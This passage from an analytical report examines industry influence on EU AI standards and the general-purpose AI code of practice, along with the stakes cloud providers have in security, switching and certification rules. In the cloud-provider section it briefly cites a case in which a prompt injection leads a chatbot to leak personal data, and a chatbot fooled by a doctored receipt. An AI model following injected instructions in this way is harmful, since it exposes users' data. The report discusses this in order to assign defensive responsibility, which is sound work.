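The true amounts per body are lower, because the grants also pay for policy work and for standards outside CEN. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that consolidating feedback while taking an active part in meetings is a full-time job. A few thousand euros a year does not buy a full-time expert, so these organisations have to choose a few committees and follow the rest lightly. That may be why ECOS does little on AI. The European Commission notes that the funding grew between 2015 and 2023 and mostly offsets the organisations' costs. The grants could cover the organisations' current work and still be too small for them to match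 a large company.

The four organisations have no vote, but they have the right to comment and submit a formal opinion on a draft at two stages, the public enquiry and the final vote. ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have had this right since 2017, and Small Business Standards since September 2024. In 2025 CEN received 57 opinions across all its fields: 38 favourable, 15 unfavourable and four abstentions. CEN's committees must consider each opinion and give feedback, but they can go ahead despite an unfavourable one.

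Money is also a problem in the national standards bodies, which hold the votes. In 2025 Bulgaria's standards body invited the country's best-known consumer organisation to join, but the organisation declined because it could not afford to. The United Kingdom has had a consumer network since 1951, which now has 50 representatives, and the government pays for their travel and accommodation. Yet Corporate Europe Observatory found only two civil-society members on the British AI committee, which suggests that general funding is not enough to draw people into such a technical and fast-moving subject. In Austria, a specialist agency created by law has represented consumers and people with disabilities in standards work since January 2023, so their representation does not depend on a charity's budget.

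### Remedies and their costs

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission to make experts' affiliations public, which would let anyone count the committee's members and see when several speakers share an employer. The Commission says data protection and copyright prevent it from publishing participant lists and minutes. CEN and CENELEC also have a code of conduct on confidentiality. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as forbidding participants to reveal who the others are, but the fuller text quoted by the Commission limits this to cases where someone uses information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes.

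Of all the remedies, publishing a list of employers by country and working group, without names, seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. An entry would look like "Germany, risk management: two software companies, one university". The list would avoid most of the privacy objection and take little work, because the national bodies already know whom they nominated. Some experts might speak less freely if their employer were on record, but their colleagues in the room often know it anyway.

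The campaign group also wants consultants to disclose which clients they represent. Counting the 24 consultants on its list as industry raises the industry share from 38% to 55%, so it matters who their clients are. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee. Disclosure would be hardest on consultants with confidentiality agreements, some of whom might leave. Somebody would also have to check the declarations, and a consultant with thirty clients may not represent any one of them. A narrower rule that applied only to clients who pay for the standards work would cover the cases that matter and expose less of the consultant's other business.

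Ernst & Young had assessed draft standards for the Commission in other fields. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about a conflict of interest, the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards. Commission staff assess them instead.

Another proposal is to give the standards committees the same rules on composition and conflicts of interest as the European Commission's expert groups. The Commission refused because experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI systems. This is a good argument against the conflict-of-interest rule, but not against limiting industry's share or requiring disclosure, neither of which requires anyone to leave because of their employer. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC,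 which sell standards.

A strict limit on industry's share would create other problems. If consultants count as industry, 78 of the 143 people named are from industry. To bring that down to a third, JTC 21 would have to remove 46 of them or add 91 people from elsewhere. Removing them would worsen the shortage of expertise. If a full-time expert cost €100,000 a year, which is only an assumption, adding 91 would cost €9.1 million, more than twice what the four organisations now receive for all fields together. A larger group may also take longer to agree, and the standards are already late.

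Grants don't require excluding anyone, and the EU already pays them. But the funded groups come to depend on the Commission, which also requests the standards and decides whether to cite them. Another existing safeguard limits the weight of countries outside the European Economic Area. Under EU rules that took effect in July 2023, CEN counts votes twice when deciding whether to accept a Commission request, once with all its members and once with only those in the area. This doesn't limit foreign companies that take part through offices inside the area.

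### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened inquiry 1974/2025 in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She also challenged the Commission's earlier claim that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

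In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted the duty to monitor but resisted opening up the drafting. In 2024 the Court had held that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling does not cover minutes, agendas or experts' contributions. It adds that releasing these would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

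In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for its detailed reply but pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

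In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) find that the EU has a range of "robust tactics" for intervening in technical standard-setting, but warn that using them could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. That risk seems smaller for a demand to publish experts' affiliations than for interference in the technical text, because publishing affiliations leaves technical decisions to the experts.

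Most recently, on 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to increase transparency around the AI standards, though the Ombudsman cannot compel it to do so. The Official Journal had already cited EN 18286 by then, so by the Commission's own reasoning the public now has a right to read that standard, but not the minutes of the meetings where experts wrote it.

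## How company drafts become standards and codes

Attendance at committee meetings is a poor measure of a company's influence, because an engineer from a large AI company can attend every meeting and change nothing, while a committee can borrow wording from the published policy of a company that sent nobody. Tracing influence therefore means comparing successive drafts with what companies asked for. Outsiders can do this only in part for the European AI standards, because the rules of CEN and CENELEC keep working documents internal. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models is easier to study because its drafters published successive versions and campaigners obtained some of the companies' lobby papers.

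*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence exerted through particular mechanisms. Under this definition, a company that persuades a regulator to adopt a good rule has influence without capture, and a bad rule that officials write with no help from industry is an ordinary policy failure. In economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms want strict rules because these keep new competitors out. Wei and colleagues also count cases where firms get rules weakened, and most of the experts they interviewed worried more about these.

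### Routes into a text

Wei and colleagues sort direct influence into four groups. Companies engage personally, by lobbying policymakers or obstructing procedures. They shape incentives through donations, threats and job offers. They shape information by setting the agenda, managing what policymakers learn, or flooding them with material. They gain cultural influence when officials share their background or defer to their status. Companies can also work through intermediaries, which Wei and colleagues say include private regulators.

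Researchers interviewed 17 policy experts about industry influence in early 2024. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and advocacy in 13. The interviews mostly concerned US government policy, where companies try to persuade someone else to write a rule. On a standards committee, company employees write part of the rule themselves, so their influence is more direct.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that work often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and that "those who already have a policy can set the frame." Suppose a committee is writing a standard for handling AI incidents, and a cloud provider offers as a first draft its internal policy, under which its own staff investigate any service failure within 30 days. Other members can amend the draft, but they now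 argue about whether 30 days is too long, and nobody may think to ask whether outsiders should investigate instead.

The provider's employee might then become editor. The editor has to follow the group's instructions and cannot insert a clause that the group rejected. But the editor words the compromises, and a tired group tends to accept wording that looks close enough.

A draft's definitions can matter more than how strictly its later clauses are worded. If the draft defines an incident as an event that interrupts the service, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice without crashing has not had an incident, so even strict clauses could fail to cover the case.

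The strength of a clause also depends on its verb. In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. If a clause on telling affected users within 72 hours uses "shall", an auditor can fail a firm that does not tell them, but the auditor has little basis for doing so if the clause uses "should". An anonymous expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements "cost industry a lot of money", and that lobbying by technology companies often kept ISO/IEC texts at the level of recommendations. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said more mildly that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. The distinction has legal consequences in Europe, because only requirements can give a firm the presumption of conformity.

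Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), which draws on interviews with JTC 21 experts, offers another explanation for weak wording. It argues that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid hard value choices, such as how much bias is too much. Both explanations could apply to the same clause, because a committee that does not want to set a bias threshold will readily accept a company's proposal to leave it out.

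Finally, a participant can delay the standard. Until a standard exists, firms keep doing what they did before, and a government that has tied its law to it may have to wait. Wei and colleagues would call deliberate delay procedural obstruction. Outsiders would find it very hard to distinguish from honest disagreement.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, already covered the management of AI. An expert who sat on both the ISO/IEC committee (SC 42) and the European one (JTC 21) described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for Article 17. A company that sells in many countries has a legitimate reason to want this, since one system and one audit would serve all its markets. A company whose staff had helped to write the standard would also have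 a head start. Corporate Europe Observatory names Marta Janczarski of Microsoft as the editor of ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42, and reported in January 2025 that she was also JTC 21's editor for the item.

The main obstacle was the meaning of "risk". The European Commission told the campaign group that ISO understands it as risk to the organisation, whereas in the AI Act it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a firm's software might screen job applications and wrongly reject more women than men. If a repair would cost €100,000 and the firm put the chance of a successful €2 million claim at 1%, its expected loss would be €20,000, so a manager who weighed only organisational risk could leave the fault alone. The small chance of a lawsuit is irrelevant if the risk that counts is the one to the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 does tell organisations to assess effects on individuals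 and society, but the results feed into the organisation's own risk assessment. The expert on both committees said the ISO definition would have let firms "balance off profit against human rights".

ISO and IEC expect their standards to use this definition, so it would probably have appeared even if the editor had not come from Microsoft. The same expert said that nobody in SC 42 challenged it until JTC 21 had to fit it to a law. The definition suited companies, and by most accounts few people on the committee had a reason to question it. That is a criticism of the committee's composition more than of anyone's conduct.

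JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, align with the international standard where it could, and diverge where it had to. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the aim of the management system. Hallensleben gave a related reason, that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes while the AI Act concerns products. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the European replacement, EN 18286, also covers an organisation's processes, though it differs in whom they are meant to protect.

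The working group reached unanimous agreement on the replacement draft on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July 2026. So the attempt to use ISO/IEC 42001 failed, even though its text was already finished and the companies had the editor and a sympathetic international committee on their side. The unanimous agreement may mean that company experts accepted a demanding text, or that the text had become mild enough for everyone to accept. Comparing the working drafts would help to settle this, but they are confidential.

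European standards bodies often adopt international texts. According to a December 2023 CEN-CENELEC report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, 35% of CEN standards were adopted directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC standards from IEC. On JTC 21's progress list, more than a third of the standards under development had a high or very high similarity to ISO/IEC ones. Cooperation agreements between the bodies give priority to international work if it meets European legal and market needs. A preference written into an SC 42 text can therefore reach European law unless someone notices and contests it, which can take a year.

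### Who gained from the delay

Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies were happy to see JTC 21 slow down, because they preferred to keep the work at ISO. Nobody has produced a document showing such a plan. The companies' opponents also contributed to the lost year, because accepting ISO/IEC 42001 would have ended the dispute at once. However, the Commission's later finding supported their refusal.

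The dispute also cannot explain why the whole set of standards ran late. The quality-management draft, which had been delayed by a year, was ready for public enquiry in October 2025, while the working group on risk management was still dealing with requests to reconsider its text and the groups on data quality and bias did not expect even a working draft before December. A shortage of experts and the difficulty of the subject probably explain more of the delay.

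By early 2026 the Commission was openly concerned. It told the Ombudsman that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to act and was considering alternatives, such as issuing guidance. Article 41 of the AI Act also lets it write "common specifications" in place of missing or deficient standards, but it had no plans to do so at that stage. The threat of common specifications would make delay less attractive to firms, because stalling the committee might leave them with rules written by officials.

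By then, CEN and CENELEC had changed their own procedure. On 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards adopted a package of measures, which CEN and CENELEC call exceptional and temporary, to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small drafting group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the formal vote and would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. Two weeks earlier, according to ETUC, the boards had stopped registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request.

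These measures address delay but somewhat disadvantage the people with the least access. The group that writes the text shrinks further, and "already active" experts are disproportionately those whose employers pay for their time. The four EU-funded organisations have two chances to submit a formal opinion, and skipping the formal vote removes one of them. A good objection raised during the enquiry does not change the version that firms first build their products around. CEN and CENELEC reply that they consulted these organisations about the decision and that the enquiry stays open to everyone. Some working-group experts still objected, and the JTC 21 chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of their concerns.

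Legislators then postponed the high-risk duties. The length of the delay depends on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The firm with the faulty recruitment software gets 16 months beyond the original date of August 2026. Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl claim that the "Digital Omnibus", the package that included the postponement, is largely the result of lobbying by big technology companies, and that the Commission adopted their key messages. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre published the accusation together with company responses. The standards committee's lateness was separate from the lobbying in Brussels, but it gave the lobbyists a good argument, because it is hard to insist on duties when the standards for meeting them do not exist.

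### The code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Instead of waiting for standards, the Commission arranged for a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet their legal duties. Euronews (2025) reports that thirteen experts appointed by the Commission started drafting it in September 2024, and some 1,000 participants could comment. Unlike a standards committee, this process did not have company employees write the text.

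Model developers had better access than other groups to the working-group chairs who drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with LobbyControl and based on insider interviews and lobby papers, describes dedicated workshops where developers met the chairs. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, vote for their favourites, and listen with their microphones off. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

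In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, which was true by headcount. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

The campaigners' strongest evidence is a comparison of the second draft, from December 2024, with the third, from March 2025.

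| Provision | Second draft | What companies asked for | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce | Google and Microsoft, in identical wording: make it optional | Listed among other risks "for potential consideration" |
| Data sets obtained from third parties | Carry out copyright due diligence | Google and Microsoft: the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof | "Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
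| Copyright infringement by the model | Prohibit infringing uses | No separate demand quoted | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

The first row is the most persuasive, because two companies made a specific request in writing and the drafters did what they asked. Corporate Europe Observatory infers from the identical wording that Google and Microsoft coordinated. They may instead both have copied from a trade association, which would make little practical difference. The third row shows only that a provision became weaker in a way companies would welcome.

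The drafters may have made the change the companies requested because they found the legal argument convincing. The companies said that the code went beyond the AI Act, which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A small, weak model can discriminate too, so discrimination arguably falls outside the definition. But the same definition also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. In a letter reported in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), eight current and former members of the European Parliament accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what legislators had agreed.

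Politics may also have influenced the third draft. Fortune (2025) reported that the lawmakers feared the EU would water down its rules under pressure from the Trump administration and companies. Between the two drafts, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could kill the technology, and the Commission's own leaders promised an innovation-friendly approach. The US government's letter against the code became public only at the end of April, too late to explain the third draft.

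The companies also had leverage that members of standards committees lack, because the Commission wanted their signatures. In the opinion piece *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati (2025) argue that some in the EU had measured the code's success by whether big technology companies signed it, which let the companies use refusal as a threat. They also say that the Commission gave a few leading US companies exclusive access to the latest version near the end of the process. In their view, the Commission had more bargaining power than it was using, because a company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act and show that its own methods are as effective as the code's. The Commission could also have adopted the code without the companies' consent.

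Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, months before the text was final, and it still declined when the code was published that July. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal is evidence against the idea that the companies got what they wanted, although Meta may have refused for political reasons that no draft could have addressed.

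### What survived

The final code lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, so the final code kept the change that Google and Microsoft had asked for.

Other provisions survived opposition. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's lobby register, opposed the second draft and warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". A non-profit representative who followed the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry also pushed back against outside evaluation of models and measures to reduce risks, though far less than against the copyright rules. Yet Gardhouse and colleagues find that the finished code requires extensive cybersecurity and misuse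 measures, and they consider it more thorough on misuse than the AI Act. Companies also asked the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act. When the code came out, the Commission said it would not do so, according to *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The later postponement covered the Act's high-risk duties.

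The pattern of wins and losses makes sense if companies fight hardest against the rules that would burden them most. Copyright rules threaten the training data for every model and invite lawsuits from publishers. Several of the large developers already had safety frameworks that covered weapons, cyberattacks and misuse, so a similar requirement added little to their burden and would add more to that of a rival without such a framework. If so, the survival of the safety provisions shows that companies did not control the code, but it is weaker evidence of how far the code pushed them beyond their existing practice.

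Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) concludes that the code could play a vital role in global AI governance despite the dispute over access. This doesn't contradict the campaigners' complaint, because the code could be valuable and still be weaker than its second draft.

### Telling capture from expertise

People disagree about whether AI policy is already captured. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 thought that US policy on general-purpose AI was not captured, although many worried about the level of industry influence. Birhane and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), want policymakers and the public to treat capture by large AI companies and governments as an emergency. Part of the disagreement comes from how capture is defined, since Wei and colleagues' definition requires showing that an outcome harms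 the public interest. Their interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only the prevention of harm came up in most of the interviews.

European standards are easier to judge, because elected legislators have already written down what the standards are for. ISO/IEC 42001's notion of risk was inadequate for the AI Act, and the Commission said so. If the Commission had accepted the standard anyway under pressure, that would have come close to capture as Wei and colleagues define it. It refused, so the episode is better described as industry influence that a public body stopped. The discrimination clause is harder to judge, because the Act's wording can support either draft.

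Useful expertise should also provide evidence that others can check, such as test results, cost figures or incident data. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) compared the sources that different types of commenter cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence overall than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and law. The paper concludes that comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information.

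The result counts against one theory of capture, but it also weakens, without refuting, the usual defence of industry's role, that companies bring the evidence. The study measured citations, and an engineer's knowledge of how a filter fails in practice may never be cited. The quality of evidence matters as well as its quantity. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work by Hemmerich and others, who found that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest.

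Officials do not always act on the comments they receive. Tran and colleagues report a study by Love of 854 US federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Tran and colleagues also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture. A company can ask for something the drafters already planned to do.

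Who supports a proposal can help show whether its wording is better or just suits its supporters. Agreement between Google and Microsoft on copyright adds little to what either said alone, since both train large models and would bear the same costs. If publishers, or small developers who compete with both, had asked for the same wording, there would be a much stronger case that it was simply better drafting. It also counts in a company's favour when its engineer argues for a test that the company's own product currently fails.

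The AI Accountability Lab, which published a summary of Birhane and colleagues' paper, draws on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries and points to binding rules for contact between government and industry. A more modest step for standards would be for ISO and IEC committees to publish each national comment on a draft, with the type of employer behind it, the wording it proposed and the committee's answer. Anyone could then repeat the exercise in the table above for a standard. US agencies already publish the comments they receive, which made Tran and colleagues' study possible.

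## What cloud providers gain or lose from a standard

Google and Microsoft lobbied on the EU's code of practice as developers of large models. They also run cloud platforms, as Amazon does, and standards affect that business differently. Cloud providers rent out computing power and sell online access to AI models, including their competitors' models. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, gives Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Services as examples. Customers of such platforms can choose among models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama. Google and Microsoft also sell finished AI products, such as Gemini and Copilot. Cloud providers also sell compliance tools, which record what a model does, filter its replies or produce reports for an auditor.

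Suppose a standard requires a yearly security test of every model, at €40,000 a test. If developers must run the tests, a developer with three models pays €120,000. If the companies that host models must run them, a cloud provider with 100 models in its catalogue pays €4 million, and rival hosts repeat many of the same tests. A company that both develops and hosts models has to work out which business the requirement hurts more. A rule that customers must keep logs for a year brings the cloud provider income, because customers have to store the logs somewhere. Customers benefit from the tests and the logs, but they would rather not pay for either, and they want to be able to switch providers.

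### Who carries a duty

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix lists security measures, called controls, and the type of company that should carry out each one. Catteddu calls it "vendor-agnostic", meaning it applies to all AI platforms and providers (*Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, 2025). The latest version has 247 controls, 13 of them in a section on the security of the model itself (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026).

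The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles. The cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure, and the model provider develops and trains the model. The "orchestrated service provider" runs the platform that connects models to a business's systems, the application provider builds the product, and the AI customer uses it. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or product, can be an application provider or an AI customer. The retailer with the refund chatbot would be an application provider if it built the chatbot and an AI customer if it bought one. A cloud company can hold three or four of these roles at once, so its duties depend partly on which role it claims for a given service.

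The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) give the cloud provider a fairly small part in model security. One control requires an assessment of the attacks that threaten each AI model. For the cloud provider, the auditor looks at network security, intrusion detection and the interfaces through which customers reach the model. That list does not require the provider to test the model by attacking it. Under another control, on making models harder to attack, the provider is only expected to add protections that complement the developer's work, such as limits on how fast anyone can send requests.

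Other controls cost the provider more. It has to check inputs for hostile instructions and outputs for harmful content, and regularly carry out red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. It also has to publish a clear account of which duties fall to it and which to the customer. If the doctored receipt got past the provider's checks, the retailer could ask to see the red-teaming results and the account of duties.

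CoSAI says each part of an AI system should have exactly one accountable party, because otherwise the developer blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team blames the model. In its example, a prompt injection makes a chatbot leak personal data. The model developer is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks, and the cloud provider for keeping customers' systems separate so that the damage does not spread. The application developer is accountable for checking inputs, and the deployer for deciding what data the chatbot may access.

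This gives the cloud provider less to do than the Alliance's matrix does. But CoSAI elsewhere assigns input checks and output monitoring to whoever serves the model to users, which on a managed platform is normally the cloud provider. CoSAI also breaks its own principle in the framework's summary table. For rented infrastructure, the table labels the same layers both "customer-owned", meaning the provider offers no default controls, and "provider-managed", meaning the provider owns and operates them. After an incident, the provider and the customer could each cite the label that makes the other responsible.

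The matrix therefore favours cloud providers on model security and burdens them on filtering and disclosure. The wording alone cannot show whether any provider asked for this. Some gaps look accidental. One control requires logs of everything a model produces, but the matching instructions for auditing cloud providers mostly cover whether computer clocks agree, apparently because someone copied them from another control. An auditor who followed them would learn little about whether the provider keeps the logs.

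CoSAI notes that Microsoft already had documentation on shared responsibility for Azure, while Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had published no such model for AI by May 2026. Customers of a provider without such a model have to work out from the contract which responsibilities are theirs.

### Inherited certification

Customers rarely inspect a cloud provider's data centres and instead rely on its certificates and audit reports, a practice known as inherited certification. CoSAI expects platform providers to maintain ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, an audit report on a service company's controls. It also lists FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services. A retailer that runs a chatbot on the provider's platform can show the provider's certificate to a business partner as evidence for the parts of the chatbot that the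 provider runs.

One audit can serve thousands of customers, which saves a great deal of work. It also favours large providers. If certification costs €2 million, a provider with 100,000 customers spends €20 per customer, while one with 2,000 customers spends €1,000. A large provider may therefore want a demanding certificate, as long as it can get one.

The certificate does not cover what the customer adds. The provider's auditor has no reason to look at the instructions the retailer wrote for its chatbot, the size of refund the chatbot may approve, or the customer records it can read. The audit may also exclude models from other developers, even if customers reach them through the certified platform, and services the provider launched after the audit.

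The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell customers to obtain the provider's report and look for gaps that matter for their own use. Customers should also track how the provider fixes serious findings, confirm that the fixes work for their own system, and consider the other suppliers the provider relies on. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell auditors to check that the customer's policy sets out the cloud provider's responsibilities. A small retailer could easily need more time to read the report properly than it spent buying the service.

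The Cloud Security Alliance offers its own two levels of assurance, both called "STAR for AI". At Level 1, a company answers 320 questions about itself and submits the answers to a public registry. At Level 2, an outside auditor assesses the company. Because both levels share a name, a customer has to check the level before relying on a listing.

Neither level shows the customer whether it complies with the EU's AI Act. Bregkou reports that the Act fully covers 50 of the matrix's 247 controls, partly covers 112 and does not cover 85. A customer needs the reverse comparison, which would show the duties in the Act that the matrix leaves out. Catteddu promised such comparisons in 2025, but Bregkou's account of the new version does not mention any.

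### Whether customers can leave

A customer changing cloud providers may have to pay fees to move its data out, rebuild software that uses the old provider's own services, and buy out its contract. In 2018 an EU regulation encouraged providers to write their own codes of conduct on switching. A working group called SWIPO, from "switching" and "porting", wrote one code for rented infrastructure and one for finished software. According to the European Commission, the group also proposed a complaints mechanism to make the codes enforceable. Providers had until May 2020 to put the codes into practice, and the Commission planned to evaluate their effect on competition before November 2022.

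The technology industry still favours this approach. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), the industry's European trade association, asked the EU to make data sharing voluntary by default under the Data Act, the law that replaced reliance on the codes. It also asked that the Commission be able to recognise codes written by industry. The request concerned data from connected devices, not cloud switching, but it is based on the same idea that companies can write workable rules for themselves.

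Few providers adopted the SWIPO codes. A recital of the Data Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, refers to the "limited uptake" of the self-regulatory codes, and the law firm Kennedys also attributes the move to mandatory rules to dissatisfaction with slow uptake. The Commission proposed the Act in February 2022, nine months before the evaluation was due. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, says the Commission began work on mandatory rules instead of making the evaluation, during the unusual conditions of the pandemic. Providers can fairly object that the EU gave up on the codes before evaluating them as planned, but even a good voluntary code doesn't help the customers of companies that ignore it.

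The Data Act, which became law in December 2023, obliges providers to remove commercial, technical, contractual and organisational obstacles to switching. *Cloud in the Data Act* (Balke, 2023), a set of slides by a Commission official, describes the terms proposed as of April 2023. The final Act changed them in several places.

| Term | Proposal, April 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Longest notice a provider can demand | 30 days | Two months |
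| Time allowed for the move | 30 days | 30 days |
| Time allowed if a quick move is technically unfeasible | Six months | Seven months |
| Deadline for the provider to claim this | 7 days | 14 working days |
| Minimum time for the customer to retrieve its data | 30 days | 30 days |
| Switching charges | End after three years | End on 12 January 2027 |

The providers got somewhat longer deadlines but lost on the main point, since the duty to let customers leave and the ban on charges both remained. The table does not show who asked for the extra time.

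The charges that remain legal may matter more than those the ban removes. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* explains that providers may still charge for extra support and for using several clouds at once. They may also charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, if the customer agreed to it in advance. Suppose a company stores 500 terabytes with a provider that charges €0.05 per gigabyte to move data out. The ban saves it €25,000, but if it has a year left on a €1 million contract with a 20% penalty, it still pays €200,000 to leave.

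Providers also have to help the customer reach "functional equivalence" with the new provider, which the legal news site Mondaq describes as a comparable experience based on the features that the two services share. This requirement suits storage and basic computing but helps the retailer less, because a chatbot that works well with one model may behave differently with another, and the retailer would have to test it again for prompt injection. Enforcement is also uneven. In March, BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, identified gaps in arrangements for applying the cloud rules consistently (BEREC, 2026).

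### Where data and ownership must lie

The EU has been working for years on a cybersecurity certificate for cloud services (EUCS). Certification would be voluntary unless another law made it compulsory, though large buyers could insist on it. EU governments disagree about whether it should cover only technical security, such as encryption and access control, or also "sovereignty", meaning whether a foreign government could get the data through the company that holds it.

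An earlier draft of the EU's cybersecurity labeling scheme would have required cloud companies from outside the EU to form a joint venture with an EU-based provider, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme*. Critics in the industry said this would severely inhibit non-EU providers. An American company can add encryption to its service in months, but to meet this requirement it would have had to share revenue and control with a local partner. The clause was not neutral, since some suppliers could not have met it with any product.

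It does address a real risk, however, because encryption gives little protection against a court order if the provider holds the keys and is subject to that court. Companies in Europe also supported stricter rules. Eurosmart's *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification* (2025), from a trade association for digital security firms, argued for an additional "High+" level and for changes to the EU's Cybersecurity Act to allow it. Both camps have a commercial interest in the outcome, since a stricter top level would bring work to companies that can meet it and shut others out of contracts.

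The text became more favourable to non-EU providers when the drafters dropped the ownership requirement. But governments still disagreed, and Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act* reported in February 2026 that a final draft was still pending. The EU has adopted only one certification scheme of any kind since 2019, according to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*.

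On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act, under which certification would rely only on technical criteria (Clifford Chance, 2026), as non-EU providers wanted. The Commission says that other parts of the proposal, together with a planned law on cloud and AI development, will deal with sovereignty and other non-technical risks, and it expects work on EUCS to resume on that basis. *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*, a study by the European policy think tank cep, also considers a common EU policy on public tenders for secure cloud services. Under such a policy, governments could choose providers based on ownership even if certification didn't consider it. American companies have won the argument about the certificate so far, but they could still lose public contracts, and they have no EU-wide certificate to show customers.

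### Which interfaces are open

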